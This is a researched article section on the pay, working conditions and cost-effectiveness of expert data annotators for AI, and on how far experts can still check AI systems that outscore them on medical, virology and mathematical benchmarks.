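Those are the rates for particular openings. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the job boards of companies that recruit people for this work and calculates each company's median advertised rate. The table shows the highest and lowest medians on 4 December 2026.

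| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Companies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The companies hire in different countries, which probably explains some of the gap. But even among roles open to US residents, the median for law, medicine and finance together ranges from $24 to $300. The lowest medical rate is also below the $50 to $60 an hour that Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* role offers to people with a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, or to master's students.

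An advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work people get. In a New York Times article that The Star also ran as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Lora Kelley reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 each per week. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives Mercor's average rate in October 2026 as $110 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor gets about eight and a half paid hours a week. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different months and earnings vary widely between contractors. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who earned in one hour about as much as another contractor earned in a week.

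### Working conditions and data quality

Developers often buy expert work through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among those that supply companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that many academic researchers use.

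Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the most detailed account of the working conditions, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. The feature doesn't measure how these conditions affect the data, so the effects on quality suggested here are inferences.

Projects can end without warning. One worker's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. On other projects, the requirements grew while the time limits and pay shrank, and new recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. Replacing people probably makes labels less consistent, because the project loses their practice. The experienced annotators who labelled the restaurant reviews agreed much more by their last batch than in their first. Irregular hours may also cause mistakes. An extract in the blog post *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) describes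 workers exchanging tips on staying awake because nobody would tell them how long the evening's tasks would last.

Mercor's contractors install software that records their working time to the second. It can deduct time it classes as unproductive, and it prompts people who haven't typed for a few minutes to confirm they are still working. Data companies say they need this software to record hours accurately and catch people who secretly use AI. But a lawyer reading a long contract may type nothing for ten minutes, so the software could discourage careful reading. One screenwriter turned it off while he read instructions, and finished slow tasks unpaid. If many people do this, the recorded times will be too short, and managers who rely on them will set time limits that are too tight for everyone.

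Workers usually don't know who the client is or what the data is for, and those who find out aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. A physician who doesn't know whether a chatbot will serve patients or doctors can only guess how much an answer should explain. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who produced the labels.

Paying more doesn't reliably solve these problems. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reviews experiments on pay, mostly with crowdworkers. Higher pay generally got more work done, but several studies found that it didn't improve the labels, and results for performance bonuses were mixed. Paying per item encourages annotators to rush, while paying per hour encourages them to work slowly. A developer therefore can't assume that physicians paid $180 an hour give better labels than those paid $37, and should test both groups on cases with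 known answers.

### Cost per usable label

The price of one label understates the cost of a finished dataset, because developers often pay for repeated labels, reviews and work they later discard. If each item gets k labels at price p, review and correction cost an average of v per item, and a share u of the items turns out to be usable, then

cost per usable item = (kp + v) / u

Suppose a physician is paid $180 an hour and takes five minutes to label an answer, so each label costs $15. Two physicians label each answer, a third settles the 22% on which they disagree, and the developer discards 10% of the answers as too unclear. Each usable answer then costs (30 + 0.22 × 15) / 0.9, or $37, before the intermediary's fee. Longer work costs far more to judge. In GDPval, one review of a model's output cost $86.

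In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) measured cost and accuracy on a task that needs some linguistic training. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. Hartmann's labels were the ground truth, and a colleague's labels agreed well with them (kappa of 0.83).

| Source of labels | Cost per comment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
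| One crowdworker who claimed expertise in English | $0.41 | 68.5% |
| One local student with good linguistics grades | $0.69 | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of both groups, about 13 people per comment | About $6 | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3, a language model with web search | Not given | 94.5% |

Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for poor work, which raised the cost of a usable crowd label to $0.93 and made the students look cheaper. But the same selection kept only two of the seven students. Calculated the same way, the cost of a usable student label would rise to $2.41, so the study doesn't show that students are cheaper. The students were more accurate, but with only seven of them, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

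Hartmann gives no price for the models because AI companies currently sell access at a loss. Donhauser and colleagues estimate one for their restaurant reviews. Three lay annotators cost £0.41 per sentence in total, while running a small model on one's own computers cost at most $0.0025. On the harder task, all four systems trained or prompted with the lay labels had a lower F1 than with the language model's labels, by 0.01 to 0.09. The expert's labels usually gave better results than either, but the expert spent several hours correcting existing labels, and starting from nothing would have taken much longer. GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost about $0.36 per sentence, close to the price of the three lay annotators.

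Experts can be affordable too when each judgement is quick, as with the SNOMED CT relations that they checked for $2.00 each.

Claims that models can label data very cheaply depend on which labels the study treated as correct. *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026) reports that twelve small models together approached GPT-4's accuracy at about 3% of its cost. In the paper's main dataset, however, GPT-4's labels were the ground truth, so the result shows how well the small models imitate GPT-4. The best source of labels can also vary within one task. In *Scaling Public Health Text Annotation* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo labelled tweets about health more accurately overall than crowdworkers did, but the crowdworkers seemed better at recognising brand names of sedatives as signs of sleep problems.

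### When the extra price is worth paying

An expert is worth paying for when the expected cost of the errors avoided is greater than the extra price. If a cheaper annotator makes errors at rate e₁ and an expert at rate e₂, each error costs L, and their prices are p₁ and p₂, the rule is

(e₁ − e₂) × L > p₂ − p₁

Suppose a hospital needs to label patients' messages as urgent or not, and one in 200 describes an emergency. A lay annotator charges $1 per message and misses 30% of the emergencies. A physician charges $15 and misses 10%. For every 1,000 messages, the physician catches one more emergency (1,000 × 0.005 × 0.20) and costs an extra $14,000. Ignoring false alarms, the physician is worth paying for if a missed emergency costs more than $14,000.

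If the labels decide whether a patient gets help, a missed emergency could easily cost more than that. But a developer who looked only at the overall error rates, 0.15% for the lay annotator and 0.05% for the physician, might think the physician wasn't worth the money.

The harm from a wrong label is usually the hardest thing to estimate, and it depends on how the developer uses the label. One wrong label among 100,000 training examples may make no noticeable difference. In a 200-question test, one wrong label can change the score of every model tested by half a percentage point.

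The hospital could also have the physician label only the messages that a model flags. If the model flags 10% of messages, and these include 95% of the emergencies, this adds $1.40 per message on average. It prevents nearly as many missed emergencies as having the physician label every message, so it pays off if each missed emergency costs more than about $1,500. This assumes that the emergencies a lay annotator would miss are no harder for the model to flag than the others.

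### Sending only uncertain items to people

Many researchers have tested using a model's confidence to decide which items people should label. In *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, Beck, Kemeter and colleagues (2025) compared a domain expert's labels of land use with those of 15 other human and automated annotators. They then simulated sending people only the images with low certainty scores. This cut the total cost by more than 50%, with what they call "minimal impact on label quality", measured as agreement with that one expert.

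The method in *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fast model's label when that model's uncertainty is low, uses a slower reasoning model when it is moderate, and sends the item to a human expert when it is high. It uses a sample of labelled items to set the two cut-offs so that, with high probability, the error rate stays below a limit chosen in advance. In the paper's experiments, this reduced annotation cost by 78.5%.

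Without such a check, a model's confidence can be misleading. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether labels from a model called Jev were at least 85% accurate when its confidence was 0.9 or higher. On the median task, 37.6% of items reached that confidence, but only 81.5% of their labels were correct. If experts labelled all the other items without error, the developer would need about 38% fewer expert labels, and about 7% of all labels in the dataset would be wrong (0.376 × 0.185).

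People should label the uncertain items before seeing the model's answer. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites savings of 50% to 96% from sending people the least certain items. It also cites evidence that people who see a model's label tend to defer to it and work no faster. Its solution is to show them two conflicting labels. Beck also found that annotators corrected a suggested label less often when they had to supply the right value themselves.

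Experts can sometimes achieve more by improving the instructions than by labelling the items. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models revised the labelling guidelines using a small amount of expert feedback, and the revised guidelines outperformed those that experts had written by hand. The study recommends using experts' time on difficult cases, such as those where models disagree. In Hartmann's study, the instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators labelled them as generic, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. The models tended to follow the instructions as written, so their labels alone might not have revealed the inconsistency.

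### Correcting model labels with a small expert sample

A developer who only needs an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, doesn't need a correct label for every answer. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model label a large number of items and uses a small expert sample to correct the model's bias. The estimate is

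estimate = average model label on all N items + average of (expert label − model label) on n expert-labelled items

Suppose a model accepts 56% of 50,000 answers. A physician labels a random 200 of them and disagrees with the model on 20, rejecting 14 that the model accepted and accepting 6 that it rejected. The correction is (6 − 14) / 200, or −4 percentage points, so the physician would accept an estimated 52% of all the answers.

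Adding the model's labels reduces the margin of error. With 200 physician labels alone, on a question where about half the answers are yes, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 points. With the model's labels added, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the differences between the physician's labels and the model's. If the two agree 90% of the time, the variance of these differences is about 0.10, and the standard error falls to √(0.10 / 200), or about 2.2 points. Matching that with physician labels alone would take 500 of them, and the extra 300 would cost $4,500 at $15 each.

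The expert sample must be drawn at random from the same set of items as the model's labels, and the developer must not have trained or adjusted the model on those 200 answers. The model must also agree with the expert often enough. On a balanced question, 75% agreement gives a variance of about 0.25, which is no better than using the expert alone, and lower agreement makes the basic estimate worse than the expert alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this loss by giving less weight to unhelpful model labels.

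High agreement with experts doesn't make a model's labels useful when nearly every answer gets the same label. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a model that calls every answer safe agrees with a perfect expert 98% of the time, but its labels don't reduce the margin of error on the estimated share of dangerous answers.

Prediction-powered inference also can't remove errors that experts share, because it treats their labels as correct. If retinal specialists mistake hard exudates for swelling, and a model trained on scans correctly finds no swelling in the same eyes, the method's correction moves the estimate away from the truth. Labelling more photographs would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong, so a developer in that position should spend the money on scans instead.

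## What can experts still judge when AI systems outperform them?

Correcting a model's labels with an expert's only makes sense if the expert is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a physician answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23

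The physician is wrong in 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, of those disagreements. If the physician's answers served as ground truth, the system would score 77%, and a perfect system would score only 80%. A hospital that let the physician overrule the system in every disagreement would make the right decision 80% of the time instead of 95%.

Even with independent errors, it would take a majority vote of seven such physicians to beat the system, and real panels share some errors.

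The physician's 80% is also an average over easy and hard questions. Physicians might be right 99% of the time about whether a dose exceeds the maximum on the drug's label. If the system is still right 95% of the time on such questions, the system is wrong in 84% of disagreements. An objection the physician can support with a label or a test result therefore deserves much more weight than a general impression that an answer is wrong.

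### Three tests on which experts scored lower

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional consists of 525 tasks of the kind that clinicians bring to ChatGPT (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). Microsoft's SDBench simulates the step-by-step diagnosis of difficult cases. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes how it and its partners built the test.

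| Test | Source of the reference answers | AI system | Experts | Who the experts were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (2026) | Rubrics by at least three physicians per task | 59.0 | 43.7 | Physicians in the matching specialty, with unlimited time and web access |
| SDBench, complex cases (2026) | Diagnoses published in a medical journal | 83% | 36% | Individual generalists with textbooks and online references |
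| VCT (2025) | Consensus of a few virologists | 43.8% | 22.1% | Virologists answering questions in their own areas |

The physicians on HealthBench Professional worked under generous conditions but couldn't use AI. GPT-5.4, inside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored them. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper, breaks the scores down by type of task. The product led by 51.0 to 42.7 on questions about diagnosis and treatment, and by 64.1 to 32.1 on writing and documentation. Writing and documentation made up only 27% of the tasks but accounted for more than half of the overall lead.

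The lead in writing probably has little to do with medical knowledge. GPT-5.4 without the clinicians' product scored 34.6 on the same writing tasks, close to the physicians. Something in the product's set-up nearly doubled the model's score. Physicians given similar instructions about what a note should contain might have improved too. GPT-5.4 also graded both its own work and the physicians'.

On ordinary tasks from clinicians' routine work, the product scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7. On the difficult tasks, their scores did not differ significantly. "Difficult" here meant difficult for OpenAI's models, which put the models at a disadvantage, so the result does not show that physicians catch up when medicine gets harder.

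Physicians wrote the rubrics for this test, and other physicians' answers failed to satisfy them. Several people with time to revise can list what a good answer needs, even if none of them would include all of it when writing alone. Experts therefore still defined what a good answer was on this test, although the system outperformed individual experts at answering.

### How much the human baseline can move

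Microsoft's test has better reference answers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built it from 304 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each report ends with a final diagnosis, usually based on a biopsy, a laboratory test or similar evidence. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answers, inventing plausible results for tests the original doctors didn't order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

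Another model, o3, judged whether each final diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3's grades on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

The human baseline was weaker. In the first version of the study, 21 generalists from the US and UK averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. Nori and colleagues had barred them from searching the web because the published cases are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks and colleagues are core resources of modern medicine and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions.

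The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addressed this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them. References therefore closed nearly a quarter of the gap to the system's 83%. The study still didn't include specialists or teams, although a generalist would normally refer patients like these. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital.

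None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so a system that was too quick to suspect a rare disease would not have scored lower for it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, which makes it less likely that the result depends on rare diseases. But the patients in both sets were simulated, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

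### When the reference answer is a consensus

For the VCT, 68 virologists submitted over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Each virologist in the human baseline received questions on methods they had named as their strengths, which favoured them, but OpenAI's o3 still outperformed 94% of them on the same questions. The virologists averaged just under six years of research experience, so a panel of senior laboratory heads might have done better.

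Models have improved since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. The comparison is inexact because the experts answered only questions in their own areas, while Beam answered all the text-only questions.

An expert score of 22% is low enough to raise doubts about the reference answers. Each one records what a few virologists agreed was the best way to solve a problem, and nobody repeated the experiments to see whether it worked. SecureBio suggests that models have learned from the advice of hundreds of specialists in papers and online forums, so they can predict the consensus better than one specialist can. If so, the test shows that models can predict what virologists as a group would recommend, but not how often the recommendation would rescue the experiment.

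SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the reference answer. The models may have found wrong reference answers, or they may share a misconception. Running the experiment would show which is true, whereas asking more virologists to vote would rely on judgments that the test has just shown to be unreliable.

### Checking disagreements against outcomes

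Even a careful comparison can leave this kind of doubt when there is no outcome to check the answers against. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study of emergency-room diagnoses by OpenAI's o1-preview and two attending physicians. Two other attending physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing the source. Blinding kept them from favouring their colleagues, but they could still have failed to recognise a correct diagnosis that they would have missed themselves.

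Microsoft's next study could have the same difficulty. The company plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to the system, and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If the two disagree about a patient, the comparison alone won't show which assessment was right. Researchers would have to follow that patient to find out what the illness was.

They wouldn't have to follow every patient. On yes-or-no questions, a system and an expert can differ in accuracy only because of the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of cases, and the system turns out to be right in a share q of those, then

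system's accuracy − expert's accuracy = d(2q − 1)

In the example at the start, the system and the physician would disagree on 230 of 1,000 cases. Suppose researchers pick 50 of those at random, establish the truth, and find that the system was right in 41 (82%). The system is then more accurate by 0.23 × (0.82 − 0.18), or about 15 percentage points, give or take 5, so 50 follow-ups are enough to show which is better.

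This method doesn't reveal how accurate either of them is. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 of the 1,000 cases, and no disagreement would flag them. There could be many more such cases if the system learned from physicians' labels. Researchers also need to follow up some of the cases on which everyone agreed.

Outcomes are also imperfect as ground truth, because doctors see what happened after the treatment they chose but not what would have happened after another. If a patient goes to hospital on the system's advice and recovers, the advice may have been right, or the patient might have recovered at home. Randomised trials can show whether such advice helps groups of patients, but they need to be very large when bad outcomes are rare, as they were in the Kenyan clinics.

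### What a proof checker leaves to the expert

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. A proof checker, a program such as Lean, accepts a proof only if it is written in a formal language the program can read and every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not a human could have found it.

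In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, so if a developer had asked a panel of experts to grade the answer "9/4" by their own expectations, many would have marked it wrong. There is now a formal proof of the 9/4 value in Lean.

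Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so an expert still has to read it. An exponent of at most 9/4 means that for any small margin ε > 0, there is a constant C such that

work for size n ≤ C × n^(9/4 + ε) for every n

The constant C has to be the same for every n. If the formal version let C be chosen separately for each n, the statement would be trivial, because C could be the amount of work needed for that n. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and the same lines would also "prove" an exponent of at most 1.

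Checking a definition takes much less work than checking a long proof, and experts are well suited to it because they know what the words in their field mean. They still need to be careful, because the faulty version differs from the correct one only in the order of two phrases. Experts also have to decide whether a result matters and explain why it is true, since Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't establish either.

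Few professional questions can be stated formally. A program can verify that a contract's payment dates are consistent, but not that signing the contract is a good idea.

### AI critics for expert graders

Another approach is to have an AI system look for flaws and let the expert decide whether they are real. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without help 60% of the time. If the help had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%.

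*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLM critics found more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that human reviewers had rated "flawless". Most of these examples didn't involve code.

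However, the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. So the contractors mostly helped by rejecting bad criticisms. A weaker expert can often do this, because a criticism of code names a particular fault, and the expert can run the program to see whether it occurs.

The 2026 study of 19 ontology engineers was less encouraging about AI help for experts. Wrong suggestions from a language model made the engineers' judgements worse, perhaps partly because the model proposed verdicts, whereas CriticGPT pointed to flaws.

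Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time alone, 95% after seeing a correct AI verdict, and 50% after seeing a wrong one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the assisted expert is right in

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.93

or 93% of cases. That looks like a large improvement on 80%, but the AI would have done better alone. The expert has also become worse at the job of catching the AI's mistakes. On the cases that the AI gets wrong, the expert's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 50%.

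Developers can measure how much an AI critic helps experts find flaws by giving them answers with known flaws, some with the critic's comments and some without. The test should include flaws that the critic misses, because an expert may assume an answer is sound if the critic finds nothing wrong. A critic from the same model family as the system that wrote the answers may miss that system's mistakes, much as models often grade their own wrong answers as correct.

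### Is checking easier than doing?

Expert oversight of stronger systems depends largely on whether people can check work they couldn't have done. They clearly can for some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take months of computing, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. Lean can check a proof that no human found. Contractors could reject false bug reports from an AI critic that found more bugs than they did. In GDPval, reviewing work took about a quarter of the time needed to produce it.

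But faster reviews can still be wrong. GDPval's experts agreed on the better piece of work only 71% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors tested the product in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which means they objected to about 28. This is good evidence that obvious errors are rare, but weak evidence about errors that a doctor wouldn't notice while reading.

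In diagnosis, how well experts can judge an answer depends heavily on what they can check it against. The physicians who graded diagnoses for Nori and colleagues could compare them with the published answer, and they agreed closely with the automated grader. A doctor using such a system on a real patient has no published answer. The study didn't test whether generalists, who solved 20% of the cases themselves, could have recognised a correct diagnosis without seeing the published answer. They might well have done so in some cases, because a proposed diagnosis suggests which test to order next, but in others the right diagnosis would have looked no more plausible than several wrong ones.

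The VCT gives reason to doubt that experts can judge a model's advice. A virologist who gives the consensus answer to 22% of the problems in their own area probably can't vet a model's suggestions reliably by reading them. They can find out whether a suggestion works by trying it in the laboratory, but each attempt may take weeks.

Forecasts eventually have right answers too, but checking them takes time. If a system gives a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, it takes about 100 resolved forecasts to show that it is overconfident. An expert who disagrees with the system today can't yet prove it wrong, and if the forecasts concern the next decade, the answers will come too late to help decide whether to rely on it.

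Research direction may be the hardest thing for experts to check. Reviewers' scores for untested research ideas barely predicted how well the finished projects did, and the researchers in TASTE agreed on proposals only slightly more often than chance unless they were confident after a discussion. Those proposals came from people and models that were not obviously better at choosing research than the reviewers. If a system were better than the reviewers, its best suggestions might be the ones they found strange.

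Experts can still check an AI system's advice piece by piece, even when they would not have thought of it themselves. If a system recommends an operation, a radiologist can order a second scan to confirm the tumour, and a surgeon can look up whether the survival figures come from a real trial on similar patients. These checks may expose a bad recommendation. If the recommendation passes every check, someone still has to decide whether the likely benefit is worth the risk, and the patient may be the best judge of that despite knowing the least about surgery.
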